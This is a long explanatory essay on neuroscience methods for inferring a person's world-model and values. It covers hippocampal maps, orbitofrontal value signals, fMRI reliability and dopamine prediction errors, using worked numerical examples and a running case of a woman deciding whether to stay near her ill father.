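An invented task shows how researchers compare brain activity with a map. A player sees a red or a blue lamp, then an empty corridor, then a prize. The corridor always looks the same, but after red it usually leads to an apple and after blue it usually leads to a key. A new round then starts, with either lamp equally likely. The corridor after red and the corridor after blue count as different states, so there are six in total. A model of the task would contain this table, where each row gives the probabilities of what comes next:

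| From | Red lamp | Blue lamp | Corridor after red | Corridor after blue | Apple | Key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red lamp | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue lamp | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Corridor after red | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Corridor after blue | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Apple | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Key | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If players could also act, for example by turning back in the corridor, the model would need a separate table for each action.

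Six states make 15 pairs. For each pair, the researcher calculates how much the two rows overlap by adding up the smaller probability in each column. The two corridors score 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. The apple and the key score 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, because the same things follow them with the same probabilities. The other 13 pairs score 0. If brain activity reflects the table, the apple and key patterns should be the most alike, followed by the two corridor patterns. If it reflects only what is on the screen, only the two corridor patterns should be alike.

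Suppose the scans give a pattern correlation of 0.30 for the two prizes, 0.20 for the two corridors and 0.05 for every other pair. These figures look like decisive evidence for the table, because across the 15 pairs they correlate at 0.99 with the predictions from the table and at 0.47 with the predictions from appearance.

But a brain might track only the stage of the round (lamp, corridor or prize) and not which colour leads to which prize. This simpler map predicts similar activity for the two lamps, for the two corridors and for the two prizes, and its predictions correlate with the scans at 0.76. Real scans are noisy enough that 0.99 and 0.76 could be hard to tell apart, and a researcher might not think to test the simpler map. The method also assumes that states with similar futures produce similar activity, but a brain could store the same table in the connections between its neurons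 and have quite different activity patterns for the apple and the key.

### Watching a map form

In mice, researchers can follow a map as the animal learns it. Sun, Winnubst and colleagues (2025), in *Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus*, imaged thousands of hippocampal neurons while mice learned to collect rewards on two subtly different virtual tracks. By the end of training, the neurons had developed separate, largely unrelated patterns that captured the structure of the task, much like a machine that moves between distinct states according to rules. In the invented task, the player's neural patterns for the two corridors would start out similar and become different as the player learned where each corridor leads. The mouse study provides stronger evidence than a single scan of a trained participant, because the patterns changed along with what the mice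 knew.

*Hippocampal-entorhinal cognitive maps and cortical motor system represent action plans* found signs of a map of actions and their outcomes in the human hippocampal-entorhinal system, medial prefrontal cortex and lateral orbitofrontal cortex. Such a map is close to the part of a world-model that matters most for decisions. In *Cocaine disrupts hidden states in the brain*, Le and Keiflin (2026) report that earlier cocaine use impaired the coding of hidden states by orbitofrontal neurons in rats. This isn't a clean test of what the map does, because cocaine affects much else in the brain.

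### Concepts and meaning in single human neurons

Courellis and colleagues (2024) studied inference in epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted to find the source of their seizures. The patients learned which button to press for each picture, and occasionally the correct answers switched without warning. A patient who understood the structure could infer all the new answers from the first unexpected result. The team recorded more than 3,000 neurons in 17 people, according to Columbia University. In the hippocampus, activity came to represent the hidden rule in an abstract form that held across different pictures. Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Learns to Make Inferences* reports stark differences between the patterns for successful and failed inferences. Of all the human results, this comes closest to showing a world-model in use, although the model was a tiny one that the experimenters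 had invented.

Other recordings show what such a model might be made of. Concept cells respond to a particular person or thing, and *Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations in human hippocampal neurons* (2024) found that a cell that responds to a noun fires again when a later pronoun refers to it. In the woman who stayed near her father, such a cell might respond to "Dad" and then again to "he". In *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context* (2026), Bausch, Niediek and colleagues recorded 3,109 neurons in 16 patients while they compared pictures to answer five different questions, such as which of two things was bigger. Of these neurons, 597 responded to particular pictures and 200 responded to the question. The brain seems to represent a thing partly separately from the task it is being used for, which would help a person apply old knowledge to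 a new problem.

Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution*, recorded 287 neurons in the left prefrontal cortex of 13 people as they listened to sentences during awake brain surgery. Forty-eight of the neurons responded selectively to one or two of nine categories of words, such as food, animals, or people and family. A decoder using the selective cells identified the category of a new word 36% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. The cells responded differently to "sun" and "son", and they became less selective when the same words came in a random order, so they were tracking meaning in context rather than sound. But the categories are very coarse. A cell selective for family words will respond to "sister" and "dad" however the listener feels about them.

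In 2026 Jing Cai and colleagues moved from prepared sentences to ordinary conversation. Dolan (2026), in *Neuroscience breakthrough uses AI to uncover the cellular building blocks*, reports that they recorded 579 neurons in eight epilepsy patients, who spoke 10,460 words on topics including their feelings, health and opinions. About 16% of the neurons tracked how deeply a word sat within the grammar of its sentence, 10% its grammatical relations and 9% its part of speech. Only about 2% encoded both grammar and meaning. Activity reflected up to five preceding words, and this effect peaked about a second before the person spoke. According to NIH's *Researchers discover single-cell brain activity that underlies human speech* (2026), the recordings predicted properties of upcoming speech whatever the topic. This suggests that much of what the team found is general machinery for building sentences,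 which the woman would use whether she said "I should take the job" or "I shouldn't".

### Who draws the map

In the studies of human maps, the experimenters designed the map and then looked for it in the brain, so they could check their results against a known answer, as the builders of image and speech decoders could. Nobody has such an answer for a person's own model of their job, family or politics. Researchers do not even know what states the model contains. "Dad is ill" might be one state for the woman, or several that differ in whether her brother has been visiting.

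Schuck's results partly test how much this matters. The scans counted against one map, the version with irrelevant facts, and cast doubt on a feature the experimenters had expected. So brain data can correct an experimenter's map to some extent. But someone had to propose each alternative, and a game with four facts, each with two possible values, has few sensible maps. If ten such facts bear on the woman's decision, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states. The 485 trials in Schuck's experiment covered each of 16 states about 30 times on average, but would leave more than half of 1,024 states without any trials.

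The participants had also practised until they made mistakes on only 2.3% of trials, and they got a written reminder after a wrong answer. This was reasonable because it meant everyone had learned the same rules, but it also removed most of the differences that someone studying an individual would want to find. Two voters who disagree about what a tax cut will do have not had this shared training and correction.

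One reply is that the experimenter need not supply the description. Language models turn words and passages into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar when the meanings are similar. Jamali's nine categories came from grouping such lists, and Cai's team used language models to analyse unscripted conversations. *Conversational content is organized across multiple timescales in the brain* used embeddings of up to 32 seconds of conversation to predict fMRI activity in eight people, who each talked for about three hours in total, on 27 topics. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*, found that the match with the brain improves as the models grow. Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code*, go further and argue that the embeddings resemble the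 way populations of neurons encode language.

Critics object that this relates one black box to another. Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) address this objection in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* by breaking embeddings into sparse features. Only a few of these features are active at a time, which gives researchers a better chance of identifying what each one represents.

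This may solve the labelling problem, but embeddings describe what "father" and "hospital" usually mean, not what the woman expects of her own father and one particular hospital. Unsupervised methods, which look for recurring patterns without any labels, could in principle find states specific to her. But those states would have no names, and the obvious way to learn what one represents would be to ask her.

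A fairer test would train one model on her brain recordings and her conversations, and another on her conversations alone. Both would then predict what she expects to happen if the hospital near her father closes, and she would say which prediction was closer. If the recordings didn't improve the prediction, there would be little reason to think they had revealed more of her world-model than her conversations had.

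## Value signals in the orbitofrontal cortex

A map of a task lets an animal predict where each action leads, but to choose an action, the animal must also prefer some outcomes to others. An influential theory in neuroeconomics holds that the brain compares different goods on a single scale of value, and that neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex encode each good's value on that scale. If that is right, a researcher could in principle use the activity of these neurons to measure, in the same units, how much a woman values staying near her ill father and how much she values a salary.

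### An exchange rate between juices

The best-known evidence comes from monkeys. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, offered them different amounts of two juices and recorded single neurons while they chose. A monkey that prefers juice A will take one drop of A over one drop of B, but will switch if the offer of B is large enough. In one session, a curve fitted to the monkey's choices showed that one drop of A was worth 4.1 drops of B to it.

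Later experiments from Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory fit choices with this curve:

P(choose B) = Φ(a₀ + a₁ ln(qB/qA))

Here qA and qB are the amounts on offer, and Φ turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The monkey is indifferent when the expression in brackets is zero, that is, when qB/qA = exp(−a₀/a₁). If a₀ is −4.23 and a₁ is 3, for example, the exchange rate is 4.1 drops of B for one drop of A. Offered one drop of A, the monkey would choose two drops of B instead about 2% of the time, four drops 47% of the time and six drops 87% of the time. A larger a₁ would mean a sharper switch and more consistent choices.

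The researcher can use the exchange rate to give every trial a value in the same units, then check whether a neuron's firing follows that value. The neuron in this table is invented. It fires at 5 spikes per second, plus 2 for each unit of value the monkey chooses.

| Offer | Choice | Drops chosen | Value chosen (in drops of B) | Spikes per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A or 2B | 1A | 1 | 4.1 | 13.2 |
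| 1A or 6B | 6B | 6 | 6.0 | 17.0 |
| 2A or 4B | 2A | 2 | 8.2 | 21.4 |

If the neuron tracked the number of drops, it would fire most on the second trial. If it tracked only the type of juice, it would fire equally on the first and third. A regression of firing on chosen value gives a straight line with a slope of 2.

Real neurons are noisier, but Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found many that followed value, whichever side each juice appeared on. *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) describes three types of cell. Offer value cells track the value of one of the juices on offer, chosen value cells track the value of whichever juice the monkey takes, and chosen juice cells track which juice that is. Chosen value cells seem the clearest evidence for a common scale, because the same line relates firing rate to value for both juices. It is harder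 to tell whether an offer value cell for juice A tracks the juice's value or its amount, since the two rise together.

The firing rate that represents a given value also depends on the range of values on offer. It typically does not depend on which other juice is available, as Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007) found in a follow-up with three juices, *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant*. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* describes how the slope of an offer value cell's response shrinks as the range grows. Suppose a cell goes from 5 to 25 spikes per second as value goes from 0 to 10. If the best offer is worth only 5, the cell will go from 5 to 25 as value goes from 0 to 5, and a rate of 15 will mean a value of 2.5 instead of 5. The monkeys' preferences did not change with the range, so something later in the circuit must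 correct for it. Dryden (2016), in *Small brain area plays key role in making everyday decisions*, reports that the neurons can also re-map when circumstances change. A researcher who recorded one of the woman's neurons firing at 15 spikes per second could not interpret that rate without knowing what other options she had been considering.

### Stimulating the signal and switching it off

In *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices*, Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020) passed electric current through the region in monkeys to test whether the animals use these signals. Neurons for different juices are mixed together there, so an electrode cannot stimulate only the cells for juice A. The team worked around this problem in two ways.

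In one experiment, the offers appeared one after the other. A strong current (at least 100 microamps) during the first offer pushed choices towards the second. The same current during the second offer pushed choices towards the first and made them more erratic. The current probably disrupted the valuation of the offer on the screen and, once both offers were known, the comparison between them.

The other experiment used a weaker current and relied on the moving scale. If offers of juice A range in value from 0 to 8, offers of juice B range from 0 to 4, and each group of cells covers its range with 20 spikes, then one extra spike adds 0.4 to the value of A but only 0.2 to the value of B. Adding the same number of spikes to both groups should therefore shift the monkey's choices towards A. Over 97 sessions, choices did shift towards the juice with the wider range. The correlation was modest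 (about 0.34) but held in both monkeys. The effect also appeared when the team changed only the amounts of juice, keeping the same two juices and leaving the electrode in place.

This is strong evidence that orbitofrontal activity affects choice, because merely disrupting that activity would not obviously favour the juice with the wider range. It is weaker evidence for a common scale, because the experiment should have had the same result if the cells encoded the amount of each juice and some other area applied the exchange rate.

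Switching the region off has given less consistent results. Setogawa and colleagues found that, with the region inactivated, monkeys took longer to choose and more often chose the less valuable option when the two values were close. In Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, inactivating the lateral orbital area made the animals' exchange rate between juices erratic. But in rats, *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports no effect, and the same group had earlier found none from inactivating the lateral part. The medial inactivation did disrupt the rats' behaviour in a different task, so the method was working. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, from another group, reports that rats need the ventrolateral part of the region for economic choices, along with part of the striatum,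 a structure deep in the brain.

In *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021) favour the theory that the region maps the structure of a task. They argue that animals do not need it for simple choices between things whose value they have experienced directly. The woman has never experienced a job in a new city, so her decision might well depend on the region. But the activity there would then reflect her world-model at least as much as her values.

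WashU Medicine quotes Padoa-Schioppa as saying that even choosing a career or a spouse probably uses this circuit. That may be true, but the researchers could estimate an exchange rate between juices only because the monkeys made about 400 to 500 choices in a session.

### The same regions across studies of people

In people, most of the evidence comes from fMRI. The monkey recordings came from the central part of the orbitofrontal cortex, but human studies usually find the strongest link with value in the neighbouring ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which is nearer the midline, and in the ventral striatum.

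Bartra and colleagues pooled 206 fMRI studies in 2013 and found that activity in these two regions rose with subjective value, both for money and for primary rewards such as food. *Neural Substrates of Food Valuation and Its Relationship With BMI*, which took its regions from their results, notes that the anterior insula and anterior cingulate cortex showed both positive and negative relationships with value. Such activity could reflect how much an outcome matters (its salience) rather than how good it is. In a smaller experiment that tried to separate the two in 18 people, *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* found that ventromedial prefrontal activity followed value but not salience, while the ventral striatum followed both.

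Several studies have looked for a single value signal shared by different kinds of goods. *Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* describes an experiment by Chib and colleagues in which activity in one part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked what people would pay for money, trinkets and snacks. In *Single-Dimensional Human Brain Signals for Two-Dimensional Economic Choice Options*, which used pairs of milkshakes, activity in the ventral striatum, midbrain and orbitofrontal cortex was similar for different mixtures that a participant liked equally, and changed when one mixture was better than another. But when the same people bid for the mixtures, the signal appeared in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and dorsal striatum instead. If the brain had one place for value, the signal's location should not depend this much on how value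 is measured. In *Economic value in the Brain*, Newton-Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues (2023) warn that the variety of tasks behind earlier maps may have confounded them, and they restrict their own meta-analysis to a single type of auction.

A more practical test is to predict choices from brain activity. In 2014, Smith, Bernheim, Camerer and Rangel recorded people's brain responses as they looked at foods without choosing between them, then used those responses to predict which foods they would pick when given a choice. The predictions were accurate enough to show that the approach is feasible, including for foods and people that the model had not been fitted to. This matters for finding values because researchers could record a person's brain responses to situations that they could never actually offer that person.

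Results for other decisions are mixed. In *When Brain Beats Behavior*, activity in the nucleus accumbens (part of the ventral striatum) and the medial prefrontal cortex predicted which crowdfunding projects individual participants would support. So did activity in the left inferior frontal gyrus, which is not usually considered part of a valuation system. *The role of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex in automatic formation of impression* tested whether people's responses to photographs predicted whom they would later choose at a speed-dating event, a decision with some personal importance. The participants' own ratings predicted their choices, but ventromedial prefrontal and striatal activity did not, and adding the brain data to the ratings did not improve the predictions.

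### Might the brain choose without computing value?

Hayden and Niv (2021) argue in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* that many of these experiments found something other than value. By value they mean the worth of each option on a single scale, assigned to the option by itself and not only relative to the alternatives. They accept that the brain can work out such values when it has to, but doubt that it normally chooses this way.

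They argue in part that people often don't need to put a number on each option to choose between them. Someone choosing between an orange and a car will take the orange if they are very thirsty and the car if they have to get somewhere. When options are more alike, people often compare them on one important feature and move on to the next only if that doesn't settle the choice. The woman might have turned down the job simply because she couldn't have reached her father within an hour. In that case she never weighed her father against the salary, so a scanner could not have found an exchange rate between them.

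Animals can also learn what to do without learning what each action is worth. In an "actor-critic" algorithm, the critic learns how much reward to expect in a given situation and calculates how far the actual reward differs from this, which is called the reward prediction error. The actor uses these errors to make an action more or less likely. Hayden and Niv give the example of four actions that yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor's weights may end up as 0, 0, 1 and 0. This is an excellent policy, but someone reading the weights could not tell that the fourth action was as good as the third, or the second better than the first.

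An experiment by Palminteri and colleagues suggests that people sometimes learn which option to choose rather than what each option is worth. Participants learned which of two options brought rewards more often and, separately, which of two others brought punishments less often. They then chose between the less rewarding option from the first pair and the less punishing option from the second. They tended to choose the one from the second pair, although it could bring punishments but never rewards. This is hard to explain if they had learned what each option was worth, but it makes sense if they had learned to pick the better option in each pair and avoid the worse one.

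Hayden and Niv also reinterpret the neural data. In one study, monkeys saw pictures that stood for 0.05, 0.10, 0.18 or 0.30 ml of juice, and a classifier could identify the amount on offer from orbitofrontal activity. But the neurons may have represented four different outcomes rather than four points on a scale. This would explain why some neurons in the region fire more as value rises, others fire less, and most show no relationship with value. In another early study, neurons responded weakly to an option when the alternative was better and strongly to the same option when the alternative was worse, which looks more like the result of a comparison than an input to one.

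A deeper difficulty is that researchers calculate value from choices, so they have no independent standard to check the neurons against. Hayden and Niv propose two tests. If neurons encode value, two pictures that each signal 0.1 ml of juice should together produce much the same response as a different picture that signals 0.2 ml, even if the monkey has never seen the combination before. The response should also stay the same when an experimenter changes a preference without changing the reward, such as by repeated exposure. They report that orbitofrontal activity has so far failed the second test.

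Walasek and Brown (2023) go further in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, arguing that there is no universal scale of value. They imagine a university choosing between two job candidates. One has the stronger research record, with an h-index (a measure of citations) of 62 against 40, and the other has better teaching ratings, at 7 out of 10 against 4. Selectors can compare the candidates as researchers or as teachers, but on this view no common quantity determines whether 22 points of h-index outweigh 3 points of teaching. The woman's salary and her father may also lack a common measure.

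### The replies

The value theorists answer the circularity by arguing, in *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices*, that once a group of neurons reliably follows the values inferred from choices, researchers can use those neurons as a second, independent measure. This would be most useful when the two measures disagree, but researchers would then need a reason to trust the neurons over the choices, and it is not obvious what that would be.

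*Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves* already reports something close to the juice-adding test. The researchers offered monkeys bundles of two rewards and recorded from 694 orbitofrontal neurons, 441 of which were active in the task. They looked for neurons that responded equally to different bundles the monkey liked equally, and whose response changed steadily as the bundles got better. A code for the identity of each bundle would produce this pattern only by luck. But a monkey may also pay equal attention to bundles it likes equally, so the result does not rule out attention as an explanation.

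Sripada (2026) gives the fullest reply in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, pointing out that an actor-critic learner still needs a single measure of reward while it is learning. Without one, it could not tell whether a change in its policy was an improvement when one action brings food and another brings safety. Value also helps people select a shortcut, since they learn which ones give good results for little effort in a given situation.

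Sripada also argues that a common scale can coexist with inconsistent choices. Suppose an employer likes candidates A and B equally, A for personality and B for work ethic, and then a third candidate much like A appears. The employer now chooses A about half as often, but B almost as often as before. A fixed utility for each candidate can't easily explain this. But if the employer's attention moves between the two qualities, and evidence for each candidate builds up on one scale, A and the newcomer will split the choices made when the employer is focused on personality.

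Sripada concedes that someone using a heuristic does not choose directly on the basis of the options' overall values. This is a reasonable middle position in the debate about how people decide, but if it is right, it leaves much less for researchers to read from the brain. If a common scale operates only during learning, the values of the rejected options may no longer exist by the time of the choice. To find out why the woman puts her father first, researchers might have needed to record her brain during the years when she learned to do so.

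### Choice and reward signals across the whole brain

Most of the studies above looked at regions that researchers already suspected were involved. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience groups, recorded from almost the whole brain. Its map, published in Nature in 2025, covers 621,733 neurons in 279 brain areas of 139 mice. About 76,000 of those neurons met strict criteria for being well isolated from their neighbours. The mice saw a striped patch on the left or right of a screen and turned a small wheel to bring it to the centre. They got sugar water if they were right and a burst of noise if they were wrong.

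Signals related to the patch appeared in relatively few areas, while activity related to the coming movement appeared almost everywhere. Responses to the reward were also widespread, but they don't show that value signals are. The mice were not choosing between different kinds of goods, so the experiment could not reveal an exchange rate. A mouse that has just received sugar water is also licking, swallowing and more alert, and the responses may reflect those changes. Still, the map makes a reward response in any particular area, such as the orbitofrontal cortex, much less impressive.

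Recordings from inside the human skull give similar evidence on a smaller scale. *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making* reports subjective-value signals in the orbitofrontal cortex, hippocampus and amygdala. In the amygdala, however, 90% of individual electrode contacts showed no significant signal, and the effect appeared only at the group level. Recordings from a patient with one or two contacts there might easily show no value signal.

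### How much a scan reveals about one person

In 2020 Elliott and colleagues examined how reliably fMRI tasks measure individuals, using the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the differences between people that remains when they are scanned again. The correlation averaged about 0.4 across 90 experiments with 1,008 participants. In two newer datasets, it ranged from 0.07 to 0.49 for the brain regions each task was meant to engage. If the woman's ventral striatum responded more strongly to money than her brother's, a second scan could easily reverse the order, so it would be unwise to conclude that she cares more about money.

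This is a smaller problem for comparisons within one person. Many tasks became popular because they produce a similar response in nearly everyone, which leaves few stable differences between people to measure. Such a task could be useless for ranking the woman against her brother and still show that her brain responds more to one option than to another.

The choice of analysis method adds further uncertainty. Also in 2020, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 teams the same fMRI data from 108 people, who had accepted or rejected gambles with an even chance of winning or losing money. The teams tested nine hypotheses, and no two teams analysed the data in the same way. One hypothesis, a basic prediction of the value theory, was that ventromedial prefrontal activity would rise with the size of the possible gain. In one group of participants, 37% of the teams reported this effect, and in the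 other group 21% did. The teams' underlying brain maps agreed better than their conclusions, so some of the disagreement came from where they set the threshold for a positive result. Even so, two laboratories could read different values from the same person's scan.

More scanning ought to help. If each session has a reliability r and the errors are independent, the average of k sessions has a reliability of

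R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Starting from a reliability of 0.4, six sessions would give 0.8, and fourteen would give about 0.9. Long scanning has already worked well for brain anatomy and networks. In 2017, the Midnight Scan Club, which scanned ten people over many nights, found features of individual brains that group averages had hidden. Kragel and colleagues replied to Elliott's team in 2021 that patterns across many voxels can also be much more reliable than the average activity of one region.

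These gains are easiest to get for things that stay stable, such as the borders of a brain network. Fourteen sessions on the woman's job offer would take weeks, and her father's health could change between scans, and her view of the job with it. The sessions could also change her decision by making her think about it more than she otherwise might.

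## Dopamine neurons and the songbird's learned goal

A brain has to learn most of its value signals from experience, and the leading account of how it does so comes from computer science. In temporal-difference learning, the learner keeps an estimate, V(s), of how much future reward to expect from each state s. When it moves from s to a new state s′, it calculates the reward prediction error:

d = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

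Here r is the reward the learner has just received, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The learner then adds a fraction of d to V(s), so the estimate rises when things go better than expected and falls when they go worse.

Suppose a light comes on without warning, and a drop of juice worth 1 always follows one step later. If γ is 0.9 and the learner corrects half of its error each time, the value of the light goes from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, and approaches 1. The state before the light keeps a value close to 0 because nothing in it indicates that the light is coming.

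| Event | d before learning | d after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Light comes on | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 |
| Juice arrives | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| Juice fails to arrive | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |

Schultz, Dayan and Montague pointed out in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997) that dopamine neurons in monkeys follow this pattern closely. These neurons lie in the midbrain and send dopamine to areas including the striatum and frontal cortex. When a monkey was first learning to touch a lever after a light to get juice, most of these neurons fired a short burst after the juice came. After several days of training, they fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing dropped when the juice should have come, more than a second after the light.

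The neurons responded the same way to a small piece of apple as to juice, and Schultz and colleagues described them as relatively homogeneous. The early recordings therefore suggested that the brain broadcasts a single number for how much better or worse things are going than expected.

### From errors back to rewards

If dopamine neurons signal d, and r is one of the terms in d, researchers might be able to work backwards from d to a person's reward function. Mineault and colleagues suggest this as a way to avoid some of the machinery needed to infer rewards from behaviour. They devote only a paragraph to the idea and leave out the algebra, but the algebra is encouraging.

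A researcher who doesn't know V can treat the error d as if it were the reward and still arrive at the same best policy as one who knows r. This is because d is r plus an extra term, γV(s′) − V(s), and Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) that adding a term of this form to a reward function never changes which policy is best. The technique, which they call potential-based shaping, works for any fixed function of the state, including a wildly inaccurate V.

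Suppose a monkey has two levers. The left one gives one drop of juice immediately, and the right one gives two drops a step later. The monkey values the starting state at 0.5 and the wait after pressing the right lever at 1, both of which are too low.

| Lever | Rewards | Discounted total | Errors | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right | 0, then 2 | 1.8 | 0.4, then 1 | 1.3 |

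The right lever is better by 0.8 on either measure. The value of the wait cancels out, because the monkey adds it on arriving and subtracts it on leaving. Only the value of the starting state remains, and it lowers both totals by 0.5. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) proves in general that shaping preserves the ranking of the actions available in a given state, because it lowers all their values by the same amount.

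In principle, then, measuring d for every possible transition would be enough to work out what is best for someone by the standard of their own reward function, but not to work out the reward function itself. The woman who stayed near her father might find the train journey to his house rewarding only because it leads to him, or she might like trains. A suitable difference in V could make the errors identical in the two cases. This ambiguity doesn't affect which policy is best, but it is a serious problem for finding her values, because we couldn't distinguish what she wants for its own sake from what she wants as a means.

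More behavioural data would not necessarily help. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) showed in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that even unlimited observation of some kinds of imperfect chooser leaves the same ambiguity. Measuring dopamine would help mainly by removing the need to assume how reliably people turn their preferences into choices.

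### Expected events and changing expectations

Measuring every transition is hard, partly because a good learner is rarely surprised. Once the monkey has learned the true values, 1.8 for the starting state and 2 for the wait, pressing the right lever produces two errors of 0, and pressing the left one produces an error of −0.8. The errors still identify the better lever, but only if the monkey sometimes presses the worse one.

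The same would be true of the woman. She expects her monthly salary and clean water from the tap, so neither would produce much prediction error, and someone who recorded her only at those moments might conclude that she didn't care about either. We would learn more from a month when her salary failed to arrive. For the large decisions in her life, she will never make most of the transitions that would be informative.

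The cancellation also requires V to stay the same throughout the measurements. Suppose the researcher records the first step after the right lever early in training, when the error is 0.4, and the second step later, when the monkey fully expects the two drops and the error is 0. The discounted total for the right lever is then 0.4, which wrongly makes the left lever look better. Klassen describes a case where such terms failed to cancel. Researchers trained an artificial agent to ride a bicycle by rewarding it for moving towards a goal, without penalising it for moving away, and it rode in circles. *Towards Sample-Efficiency and Generalization of Transfer and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes forms of shaping that let the function change over time, but to use them here, researchers would have to track how V was changing.

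Rewards also change for reasons other than thirst. Mineault and colleagues note that a person's reward function differs across life stages and social contexts. *Dopaminergic error signals retune to social feedback during courtship*, by Roeser, Gadagkar and colleagues, reports a change that happened as soon as a female appeared. When male zebra finches were courting, their dopamine responses to water and to the quality of their own singing diminished, and their dopamine neurons responded to the female's calls instead. A researcher would need separate measurements for each such condition, and it is unclear how many such conditions a person has.

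### Are dopamine neurons all reporting the same error?

Dopamine neurons don't seem to share a single error signal. In 2020 Dabney and colleagues analysed dopamine neurons in mice that received rewards of unpredictable size. Each neuron had its own threshold for how big a reward had to be to make it fire more, so the same reward could make one neuron fire more and another fire less. Dabney's team argued that the neurons together represent the whole range of likely rewards, not only the average. This would give researchers more information about what an animal expects, but they would have to determine each neuron's threshold before using its errors.

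Masset and colleagues reported in Nature in 2025 that individual dopamine neurons in mice also differ in how steeply they discount future rewards. This is a bigger problem for recovering what is best, because the theorem requires the error to use the discount factor that applies to the decision. At a γ of 0.4, the two delayed drops from the right lever are worth only 0.8, and the monkey should press the left one. Neurons with short and long horizons could likewise imply opposite choices for someone deciding whether to move away from an ill parent, and we could not tell from the recordings which horizon she ought to use.

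Some dopamine signals may not concern reward. In Nature in 2025, Greenstreet and colleagues described an action prediction error in the tail of the mouse striatum, a dopamine signal that reflects how unexpected a movement is in the circumstances. They think it helps animals form habits by strengthening the actions they usually take in a given situation. If researchers mistook this signal for a reward prediction error, they would wrongly conclude that the mouse likes unusual movements.

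In temporal-difference learning, an animal learns how much juice to expect after a light. More radically, Jeong and colleagues proposed in 2022 that the animal looks back from the juice and learns how often a light came before it, and that dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. In several experiments, their model predicted dopamine release in mice better than a standard temporal-difference model did. If they are right, dopamine might reveal more about how an animal builds its world-model than about its rewards, and the algebra above would not apply.

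Defenders of the prediction-error theory replied that the standard model had failed because of how it divided the experiment into states. Qian and colleagues (2025) gave mice extra rewards between trials, which weakened the dopamine response to an odour that predicted reward. When a second odour came before the extra rewards, the response to the first odour largely persisted. A temporal-difference model with a suitable description of the waiting periods explained both results, and the rival model did not. This seems to favour the older theory, but if it fits the data only with the right states, anyone who wants to recover a reward function must first know how the animal divides its experience into states. Researchers don't know this for people outside simple tasks.

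### Measuring dopamine in people

Researchers have tested the theory directly in a few surgical patients. In 2009 Zaghloul and colleagues recorded from the substantia nigra, a midbrain region that contains dopamine neurons, in ten people with Parkinson's disease. The patients played a card game for virtual money during surgery to implant electrodes for their treatment. Neurons that were probably dopaminergic fired more after unexpected wins than after unexpected losses, but their firing did not differ between expected wins and expected losses.

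Kishida and colleagues (2016) measured dopamine itself, several times a second, in the striatum of 17 patients with Parkinson's who were betting on a simulated stock market. The results did not match the ordinary prediction error. A better-than-expected return raised dopamine after a large bet but tended to lower it after a small one. The researchers concluded that the signal combined how well the patients had done with how well they could have done by betting differently. If we used the equation above to work backwards from this signal, some gains would look like punishments.

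Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons, so these patients may not be typical. Sands and colleagues (2023) measured dopamine in people with essential tremor, a different disorder, and found that it tracked errors in predicting both rewards and punishments. However, they had only three participants. All of these experiments used money or points in short games, and none came close to testing whether dopamine tracks how well a person meets a standard adopted from someone else.

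### How a young finch judges its own song

Zebra finches provide that test. A young male memorises the song of an adult tutor, usually by about 35 days of age, and then practises until his own song settles at around 90 days. The learning is partly social. *Neural circuit for social authentication in song learning* notes that young birds learn to sing well from live tutors but poorly from recordings they hear passively. The young bird learns without food rewards for singing well, so he needs some other way to judge how he is doing.

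In *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds*, Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues tested whether dopamine neurons carry this judgment by making adult finches think they had sung badly. While a bird sang, a computer played a 50-millisecond sound over a particular syllable in a little under half of its renditions, chosen at random. Of 125 neurons recorded in 26 birds, 17 responded to the manipulation. Their firing fell by about 75% on average after a distorted syllable. When the syllable was left undistorted, they fired more than usual at the moment the distortion would have occurred.

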